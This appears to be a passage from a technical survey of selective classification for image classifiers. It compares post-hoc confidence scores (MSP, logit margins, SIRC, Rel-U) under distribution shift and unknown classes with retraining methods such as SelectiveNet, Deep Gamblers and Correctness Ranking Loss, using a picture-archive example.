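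Dadalto and colleagues ran a similar test of Rel-U, which learns which pairs of classes the network confuses. They fitted it on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on the most severely corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, which has 19 kinds of corruption. Average accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points. The table shows some results for a ResNet-34 with 1,000 fitting images. The last two columns give FPR95, counted as the share of errors accepted.

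| Corruption | Error AUROC, DOCTOR | Error AUROC, Rel-U | Errors accepted, DOCTOR | Errors accepted, Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.91 | 0.91 | 30% | 33% |
| Defocus blur | 0.75 | 0.82 | 60% | 49% |
| Fog | 0.73 | 0.81 | 78% | 56% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.70 | 76% | 68% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 85% | 87% |

Rel-U had a higher AUROC than DOCTOR on 14 of the 19 corruptions, tied on four and was lower on one. Its average AUROC was 0.78, against 0.75 for DOCTOR. On a DenseNet-121, however, Rel-U was higher on only ten corruptions and lower on six, and the averages differed by less than 0.01. Because the comparison is with DOCTOR, it gives only indirect evidence about MSP. Under Gaussian noise, both Rel-U and DOCTOR were only a little better than chance.

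### Margins and the scale of the logits

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* recommends margins because their ranking does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant $\lambda$ acts like a temperature of $1/\lambda$, so it can change how MSP ranks the predictions. The paper proves that as $\lambda$ grows, the rankings by entropy and the Gini index approach the ranking by logit margin, as the MSP ranking does.

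Its example has four classes in a plane, with means at $(\pm0.71,\pm0.71)$ and a variance of 0.15 in each direction. The best classifier simply picks the quadrant that the point lies in. With the paper's logits, the MSP of a point $(x_1,x_2)$ works out as

$$\text{MSP}=\frac{1}{\bigl(1+e^{-\sqrt2\,\lambda|x_1|}\bigr)\bigl(1+e^{-\sqrt2\,\lambda|x_2|}\bigr)},$$

while the logit margin is $\sqrt2\,\lambda$ times the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, the distance to the nearest boundary. Take the points (1.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). At $\lambda=1$ their MSPs are 0.45 and 0.41, so MSP prefers the first, which lies almost on a boundary. The margin prefers the second. The margin is right, since the true chances of a correct prediction are 0.72 and 0.96.

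In this example, the right value of $\lambda$ is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, because the softmax outputs then equal the true class probabilities and MSP is ideal. This contradicts the paper's argument that no value is inherently the right one. The experiment tried only 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The example supports the weaker conclusion that the margin is a safe choice for someone who has no labels for finding the right scale.

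Distance to the boundary also matters under covariate shift, because small changes to an input tend to cause errors on points near a boundary. When the experimenters moved each coordinate by a random amount of up to 0.5, the margin still ranked errors best. When they moved each coordinate by up to 2, the classes overlapped so much that the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

The paper also proposes a geometric margin, which corrects for the length of each class's weight vector $w_j$ in the last layer. With $\phi(x)$ for the features and $b_j$ for the class's bias, it computes

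$$d_j=\frac{w_j^\top \phi(x)+b_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

and subtracts the second-largest $d_j$ from the largest. This needs the last layer's weights as well as the logits. It can also favour a class that the network did not predict. If two classes have logits of 6 and 4 and weight vectors of length 2 and 1, their distances are 3 and 4. The network predicts the first class, but the geometric margin of 1 is a margin in favour of the second.

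The main experiments covered ImageNet, animal photographs from camera traps (iWildCam) and Amazon product reviews. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, with EVA as the ImageNet classifier. The second column in each pair adds shifted inputs to the original test set: corrupted copies for ImageNet, new camera locations for iWildCam and new reviewers for Amazon.

| Score | ImageNet | With shift | iWildCam | With shift | Amazon | With shift |
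|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Geometric margin | 2.43 | 4.78 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 34.4 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.58 | 6.78 | 15.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 20.1 |

The margins beat MSP on ImageNet with and without the corrupted images, and the result was the same for the other three ImageNet networks in the study. On the other two datasets, the margins had no real advantage on either the original or the shifted inputs. Whether the margin helps seems to depend more on the network than on the shift. Heng and Soh's results are mostly consistent with this, although MSP beat the margin on their ResNet-50 when sketches were mixed in. Which score works best can also depend on the type of corruption. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, stability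 under small image changes beat the margin on noisy images.

### Why an old cut-off can fail

The coverages for the ResNet-50 come from cut-offs that Cattelan and Silva chose separately for each test set, using its labels. They show what is possible with a new cut-off, but an archive that keeps its old one gets a different result. Let $r$ be the classifier's error rate, and suppose the cut-off accepts a share $g$ of the correct predictions and a share $f$ of the errors. The error rate among accepted predictions is then

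$$\frac{r f}{r f+(1-r)g}.$$

Suppose the cut-off accepts 60% of correct predictions and 5% of errors. The ResNet-50's error rate on ordinary images is 19.2%, so 1.9% of the accepted predictions are wrong. If the error rate rises to 41.1%, as it does at corruption level 2, and the acceptance rates $f$ and $g$ stay the same, 5.5% are wrong. The score separates errors from correct predictions as well as before, but the archive misses its 2% target because the network makes more errors. In practice $f$ and $g$ change too, since corruption can lower the network's confidence or make errors harder to recognise.

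Even an ideal score can miss an error target when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the target is 2%, and a cut-off on the score accepts equal numbers of day photographs with a 1% chance of error and night photographs with a 3% chance. The average error is then 2%. If 90% of the accepted photographs later come from the night, the average rises to 2.8%, although the score is still exactly right for every photograph. Accepting only predictions with at least a 98% chance of being correct would meet the target for any mixture, as long as each image keeps the same chance of error. But that requires probabilities that are correct for each input, and Cattelan and Silva cite earlier evidence that calibration can worsen under shift, especially after temperature scaling.

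The archive can look for a warning sign without any labels by checking whether coverage has changed. In the ResNet-50 example, coverage falls from 49% to 37%. But the error rate can change even if coverage doesn't, so the archive also needs to label some accepted photographs from the new source. The simple binomial bound for a single cut-off applies because the archive chose the old cut-off before those labels existed.

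### Inputs from unknown classes

When some inputs belong to unknown classes, a confidence score has to rank correct predictions above both misclassified inputs from known classes and inputs from unknown classes, whereas a detector of unknown classes only has to rank all known inputs, including misclassified ones, above unknown ones.

Suppose two scores each rank eight correct predictions, two ordinary errors and two inputs from unknown classes, from most to least confident. The first score ranks the eight correct predictions highest, followed by an unknown input, an error, the other unknown input and the other error. The second ranks the two errors highest, then the eight correct predictions, then the two unknown inputs. The second score is better at detecting unknown classes, with an AUROC of 1 compared with 0.85 for the first. But the archive needs to separate correct predictions from everything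 that should be rejected, and at that task the first score has an AUROC of 1 and the second has 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested the energy score on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants as the unknown inputs. Energy detected the unknown inputs better than MSP did, but it was no better at separating them from correct predictions. Its advantage came from scoring errors on the known classes more like correct predictions, which helps detection but harms selective classification.

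MSP has its own weakness, because the softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 0.90 for an unknown class, 0.09 for cat and 0.01 for dog. A network that has learned perfectly, but only from cats and dogs, gives cat a probability of 0.09/0.10, so the MSP is 0.9. A second image is certainly a cat or a dog, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and gets an MSP of 0.6. MSP ranks the first image higher, although its predicted label has a 91% chance of being wrong.

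Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when both kinds of failure occur. Let $P(x)$ be the highest true class probability among known inputs, and let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of known and unknown inputs. The rule is to reject when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-P(x)\bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

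The constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ reflect the penalties for rejecting a known input and for accepting an unknown one. If $c_{\text{out}}=0$, the rule depends only on the chance of an ordinary error, as in Chow's rule. If the two constants add up to 1, it depends only on the density ratio, so it only detects unknown inputs.

The rule can make decisions that no single cut-off on $P$ could. With $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, it rejects an image with $P=0.99$ and a density ratio of 0.5, because the left side is 0.006 + 0.15 = 0.156. It accepts an image with $P=0.90$ and a ratio of 0.05, because the left side is 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.075.

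A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in this rule with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two. The first combines existing scores, such as MSP for the chance of an error and a gradient-based detector for the density ratio. It needs only data from the known classes and can leave the classifier unchanged. The second also uses a sample that mixes known and unknown inputs, and learns both scores by minimising new loss functions, so it involves more training than post-hoc methods normally do. In image experiments, both performed competitively with existing methods. However, the right constants depend on the proportion of unknown inputs, which an archive's staff seldom know in advance.

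### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis combine two scores in a way that mostly preserves MSP's ranking of ordinary inputs. Their method, SIRC, takes a softmax score $S_1$ with maximum $S_1^{\max}$ and a feature score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for unknown inputs. For $S_2$ they use either the sum of the absolute feature values or a measure of how far the features lie outside the directions typical of known data. The combined confidence is

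$$C=-\bigl(S_1^{\max}-S_1\bigr)\Bigl(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\Bigr).$$

They set $a=\mu-3\sigma$ and $b=1/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on known data. This requires no unknown examples.

With MSP as $S_1$, the first bracket is the probability outside the predicted class, and the second is a penalty factor for unusual features. It is 1.05 when $S_2$ is average, 1.14 when $S_2$ is one standard deviation below average, and 21 when $S_2$ is six below. A prediction with an MSP of 0.90 and average features scores −0.105. One with an MSP of 0.98 and features six standard deviations below average scores −0.42, so it ranks lower. Simply adding or multiplying the two scores would let ordinary variation in the features change the ranking much more.

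The same formula limits how far SIRC can lower the score of a very confident prediction on an unknown input. With an MSP of 0.9999, the same extreme features lower the score only to −0.002, which is still higher than the score of an ordinary prediction with an MSP of 0.99. If the MSP rounds to 1, the features have no effect.

Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC matched or beat MSP on a wide range of unknown inputs and convolutional networks. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* added 17,256 photographs from unknown classes to the 50,000 from ImageNet, and in that test SIRC did worse on EVA. The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, both over the whole curve and averaged over the strictest 10% of coverage.

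| Score | Whole curve | Strictest 10% of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| SIRC with a softmax score | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| Energy | 18.1 | 27.3 |
| Logit margin | 11.7 | 1.04 |
| Geometric margin | 11.6 | 1.20 |
| Nearest neighbour | 10.8 | 1.18 |

Among the most confident predictions, the margins and the nearest-neighbour score had average error rates near 1%, compared with 13% for MSP. Nearest neighbour did best over the whole curve, but the comparison favours it because the experimenters chose the number of neighbours that gave the best results.

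The margin's ranking worsened only slightly, although its AURC rose from 2.39 on ImageNet alone to 11.7. The unknown classes raise the overall error rate from 11% to 34%, and at that rate even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 6.6. The margin's NAURC rose only from about 0.16 to 0.19, while nearest neighbour's improved from 0.37 to 0.15. The paper also tested a mixture with both corrupted and unknown images, where the margins did best. Unknown classes made up under 2% of that mixture, so this result is weak evidence about semantic shift.

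Rel-U's test on unknown classes is narrower, because Dadalto and colleagues fitted the method on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and then tested it on the same two datasets, after removing 13 similar classes. An archive would need examples of its future unknown classes to fit Rel-U the same way.

Inputs from unknown classes also make an old cut-off less reliable. Suppose the archive's cut-off accepts 55.3% of known photographs, and 2% of those accepted are mislabelled. Suppose it also accepts 20% of photographs from unknown classes, whose labels are always wrong. If one photograph in ten is from an unknown class, the error rate among all accepted labels rises to 5.8%, although it is still 2% for the known photographs.

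### A benchmark with several causes of failure

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores across many types of shift. They trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, camera-trap photographs, ImageNet categories grouped into 13 broader classes, and tissue slides from CAMELYON-17. They tested the classifiers on new images from the same source, corrupted images, unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, and unknown classes that were similar to the training data or very different. They removed ordinary errors from the unknown-class tests, so those results do not measure both kinds of failure together.

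None of the published alternatives beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Max logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar subgroups | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unknown classes, CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
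| Unknown classes, TinyImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |
| Unknown classes, house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The detectors outperform MSP only when the classes are unfamiliar. ConfidNet and the other learned scores also lost their advantages outside the settings their inventors had tested. On the camera-trap photographs, with a convolutional network, ConfidNet's AURC was 143, compared with 62 for MSP.

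The benchmark included neither the logit margin nor MaxLogit-pNorm, so it does not contradict their gains on ImageNet. It does show that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. On the grouped ImageNet data, the usual 32-bit precision rounded the MSP to exactly 1 for 53% of a vision transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit precision raised error AUROC from 0.889 to 0.944, which is a larger gain than many new scores achieve.

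No score is best in all of these tests, and newer work has not found one that is. Shin and Kim's 2026 score, which combines MSP with distance, did only slightly better than MSP on altered versions of ImageNet.

The medical imaging dataset CAMELYON-17 has only two classes, tumour and normal tissue, so switching from MSP to entropy or the logit margin changes nothing. Any improvement has to come from the features or from a different classifier. With a convolutional network, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than MSP on slides from the same source, 5.0 against 10.1, but the results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them. On the shifted slides the figures were 132 and 143, so the shift raised AURC far more than ConfidNet lowered it.

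## When is retraining worth it instead?

A post-hoc score can only rank the predictions that the frozen network already makes. If the network makes too many errors, or its features contain too little information about which predictions are wrong, retraining is the remaining option. Several methods train the network to estimate confidence, through an extra output or through the loss. Much of their benefit seems to come from improving the classifier, and the extra output is often a worse confidence score than MSP.

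### The limits of a frozen network

A network's accuracy limits how many of its predictions can be accepted, even with a perfect confidence score. If the accuracy is $a$ and the user tolerates an error rate of $\rho$ among accepted predictions, the highest possible coverage is $a/(1-\rho)$. For a network with 85% accuracy and a 2% error rate, that is 86.7%. An archive that has to label 90% of its photographs automatically at the same error rate needs a network with at least 88.2% accuracy, so no post-hoc score can make the 85% network meet that requirement.

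The features can also be the limit. Suppose a network maps a photograph of a husky and one of a wolf to the same features and labels both "husky". Every score computed from those features gives the two predictions the same confidence. Retraining can change the features, so the new network might label both animals correctly or at least be less confident about the wolf. (ConfidNet's second encoder goes back to the image, so it could in principle separate them too.)

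*SelectiveNet* also argues for retraining, using the analogy of an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer only five. Alice studies the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten, so Alice should get the better grade. Similarly, a network that will accept only 70% of its inputs could specialise in those inputs. The analogy is imperfect because hard examples can also teach a network features it needs for easy ones. Without an auxiliary output that trains on every example, SelectiveNet itself tends to overfit to the wrong subset.

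### Networks that learn to abstain

SelectiveNet has three outputs on top of shared features. One predicts the class, one gives a selection score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary output also predicts the class but serves only during training. With $\ell_i$ for the prediction loss on example $i$, $\hat\phi$ for the average selection score and $c$ for the target coverage, the selective part of the loss is

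$$\mathcal L_{(f,g)}=\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\lambda\,\max(0,\,c-\hat\phi)^2.$$

The first term falls when examples with a high loss get low selection scores. By itself, it would let the network select only a few very easy examples, so the second term penalises coverage below the target. With $\lambda=32$, the value used in the experiments, a coverage of 0.6 against a target of 0.7 adds 0.32 to the loss. The full training objective gives equal weight to this loss and to the auxiliary output's ordinary loss. The user has to train a whole new network for each target coverage.

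On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for MSP on an ordinary network. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. On 10,000 test images, SelectiveNet would make about 41 fewer errors at 90% coverage and seven fewer at 70%. Because SelectiveNet used a separately trained network for each coverage, these differences may reflect changes in accuracy as well as changes in how predictions were ranked by confidence.

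Deep Gamblers, a method from 2019, adds one output for abstaining and treats the network's probabilities as bets. A bet on the true class $y$ pays $o$ times the stake, a bet on any other class is lost, and the network keeps whatever it puts on abstention. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the final amount:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\bigl(o\,p_y+p_{C+1}\bigr).$$

Suppose $o=2$ and the most likely class has a true probability $P$ above 1/2. The expected loss is then lowest when the model bets $2P-1$ on that class and reserves $2(1-P)$. The reserve is 0.2 when $P=0.9$ and 0.8 when $P=0.6$. If no class has a probability above 1/2, the best choice is to reserve everything. A perfectly trained reserve would therefore rank predictions with $P$ above 1/2 by $P$, the ideal score from Chow's rule, and tie all the others.

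Self-Adaptive Training, from 2020, also adds an abstention output, but it revises the training targets as it goes. For each training example it keeps a running average $t_i$ of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. After an initial period of ordinary training, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_i\Bigl[t_i\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+(1-t_i)\log p_{C+1}(x_i)\Bigr].$$

*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) explains that the loss is ordinary cross-entropy when $t_i$ is close to 1 and teaches the network to abstain when $t_i$ is very small. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", and the network keeps giving cat a probability of only 0.05. The target becomes 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for abstention, so training does little to make the network memorise the wrong label. This could improve the classifier even for users who ignore the abstention output.

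Both methods require training the network with its extra output, but the user can then move the cut-off to get any coverage from the same network.

### Training the ranking, or changing the data

Correctness Ranking Loss trains the softmax probabilities themselves to rank well. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, count how often the network classifies each training image correctly over the course of training. Write $c_i$ for that share and $\kappa_i$ for the current confidence. For a pair of images with $c_i>c_j$, the loss is

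$$\mathcal L_{\text{CR}}=\max\bigl(0,\;(c_i-c_j)-(\kappa_i-\kappa_j)\bigr).$$

If the network has been right on one image 95% of the time and on another 60% of the time, their confidences should differ by at least 0.35. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by only 0.1, so the loss is the shortfall, 0.25. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a constant, to the usual cross-entropy. Each image in a batch is paired with the next one, and the network has already computed their outputs, so the loss adds very little computation.

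The counts also help because post-hoc methods have few mistakes to learn from. A trained network classifies almost all its training images correctly, but it got many of them wrong earlier in training, and the counts show which ones were difficult.

On CIFAR-10, Correctness Ranking Loss cut the AURC of a 110-layer ResNet from 0.0091 to 0.0060. Accuracy was 94.1% without the loss and 94.0% with it, so the improvement came from better ranking. NAURC fell from about 0.13 to 0.07. On a VGG-16, NAURC fell only from 0.084 to 0.081, perhaps because that network already ranked its errors better. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses Correctness Ranking Loss as a baseline, alongside a loss that targets AUC directly.

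OpenMix, from 2023, changes the training data. It blends each training image $x$ with an image from outside the known classes and adds a reject class to the network. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% outside image gets a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for reject. With $\ell$ for cross-entropy, $\tilde x$ for the blended image and $\tilde y$ for its target, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\ell(x,y)+\gamma\,\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y),$$

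where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the blends. Ordinary mixup gives the remaining probability to another known class, whereas OpenMix gives it to rejection. The method needs a collection of outside images as well as the original training set.

Zhu and colleagues propose training towards flat minima, which are sets of weights where small changes hardly increase the loss. They reason that correct predictions should have larger confidence margins if small changes to the weights do not turn them into errors. They report that this training lowers confidence on errors while largely preserving it on correct predictions. They also found that overfitting can easily worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence, so the number of epochs may matter as well as the loss.

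### Does the extra output help?

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) trained networks with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, discarded each method's distinctive selection score or abstention output, and ranked the same networks' predictions by MSP instead. Selective performance generally improved, though not for Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the methods owed their strong results to training a classifier that generalises better, not to their selection mechanisms.

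*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for two of the methods. The table shows error rates among accepted predictions on CIFAR-100.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, own score | SelectiveNet, MSP | Deep Gamblers, own score | Deep Gamblers, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 90% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
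| 70% | 12.1% | 8.9% | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 1.1% |

The 1,000 predictions ranked highest by SelectiveNet's own score included about 90 errors, compared with about 11 when ranked by MSP. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the abstention output of Deep Gamblers barely separated correct predictions from errors. Its error rate was 20.8% at full coverage and 18.9% at half coverage, where MSP reached 6.2%. SelectiveNet's own score and its MSP gave much closer results on that dataset, and almost equal results on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models.

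Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weakness to overfitting. SelectiveNet learns its selection score from the losses on training images. Late in training, almost all of those losses can be low, which leaves few difficult examples to learn from. Post-hoc meta-models trained on the classifier's own training set have the same problem.

It is less clear how much these methods improve the classifier. On ImageNet-100, the error rate at full coverage was 21.8% for an ordinary network, 21.1% for SelectiveNet and 20.8% for Deep Gamblers. On CIFAR-100, it was 22.3% for the ordinary network, and the study lists two results for Deep Gamblers, 21.7% and 22.4%. Differences this small could be due to chance in training. The study also reports the ordinary network's error rate only at full coverage, so it does not show how well MSP would have ranked that network's predictions.

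A learned score can still beat MSP. Mishra and colleagues add a term to SelectiveNet's loss that pulls the selection score towards a power of the MSP:

$$\mu\,\bigl(g(x)-\text{MSP}(x)^{\gamma}\bigr)^2.$$

On ImageNet-100, the resulting selection score had an error rate of 3.3% at 50% coverage, compared with 5.6% for MSP on the same network, and it outperformed MSP from 20% to 90% coverage. This is surprising because the score was trained to imitate MSP. On CIFAR-100, however, MSP was better at most coverages. Feng and colleagues' finding is therefore a good reason to test MSP on any retrained network, but it does not prove that every learned output is worse than MSP.

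*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* cites Feng and colleagues as showing that training-based scores do not outperform simple ones. That summary is fair, but the result does not imply that the training methods are useless, because the experiment kept the retrained networks and replaced only their scores.

### Comparing a retrained network with a frozen one

Dadalto and colleagues object that studies often compare network-detector pairs and then credit the detector with the difference. They raise this objection to the original evaluation of OpenMix, which compared networks with different error rates and did not tune the temperature or input perturbation of the post-hoc methods. Their own experiments test each detector on each network. The table gives the share of errors accepted for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions.

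| Training method | Accuracy | MSP | ODIN | DOCTOR | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 73.8% | 45.1% | 41.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| LogitNorm | 73.7% | 66.4% | 60.8% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 48.7% | 41.4% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| OpenMix | 72.5% | 52.7% | 51.9% | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| RegMixup | 78.4% | 49.7% | 45.5% | 43.3% | 40.0% |

With mixup, the share of errors accepted rises by 3.6 percentage points under MSP, falls by 3.8 points under DOCTOR, and barely changes under ODIN, the tuned version of MSP. A study that used only one of these detectors could therefore conclude that mixup hurts, helps or makes no difference.

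Even with MSP, the mixup network might be the better choice. Out of 1,000 images, the ordinary network misclassifies 262, and MSP accepts 118 of those errors at this threshold. The mixup network misclassifies 225, and MSP accepts 110. MSP rejects a smaller share of the mixup network's errors, but there are fewer errors to begin with. It also accepts more of the mixup network's correct predictions, so the error rate among accepted labels is 13.0% instead of 14.4%.

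OpenMix did worse than ordinary training with all four detectors on all four combinations of network and dataset in the study. Its accuracy was also lower on three of the four combinations. These results cover only one threshold, but they show that a training method designed to detect errors can fail outside its original experiments.

A user choosing between complete systems should compare their error rates at the required coverage, without adjusting for differences in accuracy. To find out whether training improved the confidence ranking, it is better to compare networks of equal accuracy, or to use NAURC or error AUROC. Even then, the networks make different errors, and one network's errors may be easier to detect.

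The ordinary network should also get the best post-hoc score available. Cattelan and Silva say the right way to compare training-based and post-hoc methods is not obvious, but they favour comparing models after post-hoc tuning. This means fitting the same scores, such as MaxLogit-pNorm, to both networks on hold-out data and keeping MSP wherever it does better. A training method that fixes the same fault as the post-hoc score may lose its lead over MSP once both networks are tuned.

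Both networks should also have access to the same data. If the post-hoc score is tuned on 5,000 labelled images, the retrained network should be able to use them for training or for tuning its own score. If OpenMix gets outside images, an ordinary network could use them for pretraining. Training time should match too, since a longer schedule can change accuracy without any new loss. Each network also needs several training runs, as the two CIFAR-100 results for Deep Gamblers show.

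Recent comparisons meet only some of these conditions. Rabanser and Papernot compared ordinary networks, Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-100, using the same three architectures and averaging over five random seeds. Self-Adaptive Training slightly reduced the excess AURC, and the ensembles reduced it most. But the only post-hoc correction was a temperature fitted for calibration, and excess AURC does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. They also note that training methods change ranking and accuracy together, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

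*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) is a broader comparison of 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. It includes Feng and colleagues' approach of training a network with a selective loss but scoring it by MSP. It found that no method was clearly best, because the right choice depended on what the user wanted.

### The costs of training again

Retraining requires the original training data or a good substitute, and someone who has downloaded a network may have neither. It also takes more computation. Using SelectiveNet at six target coverages means training six networks, while a post-hoc score can be tuned on stored logits without retraining the network.

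Retraining also changes the network's predictions, and some that were correct can become wrong. If the error rate falls from 21.8% to 20.2%, the new network makes 16 fewer errors per 1,000 images, but it might do this by correcting 60 old errors and adding 44 new ones. Some of the picture archive's published labels would then conflict with the new network's, and in some of those cases the published label would be right.

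Retraining changes both the network's errors and its scores, so any guarantee on the old cut-off no longer applies. The archive can still use its labelled hold-out photographs, because their true labels don't depend on the network. If they played no part in the retraining, the archive can run the new network on them and compute a new bound. If it also uses them to choose between the old and new networks, the bound has to account for the cut-offs it considered on both.

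Most of these drawbacks are much smaller for a developer who is about to train a network anyway. Using Correctness Ranking Loss adds almost no computation to training, and leaving out label smoothing adds none. The developer can still tune a post-hoc score on the finished network.
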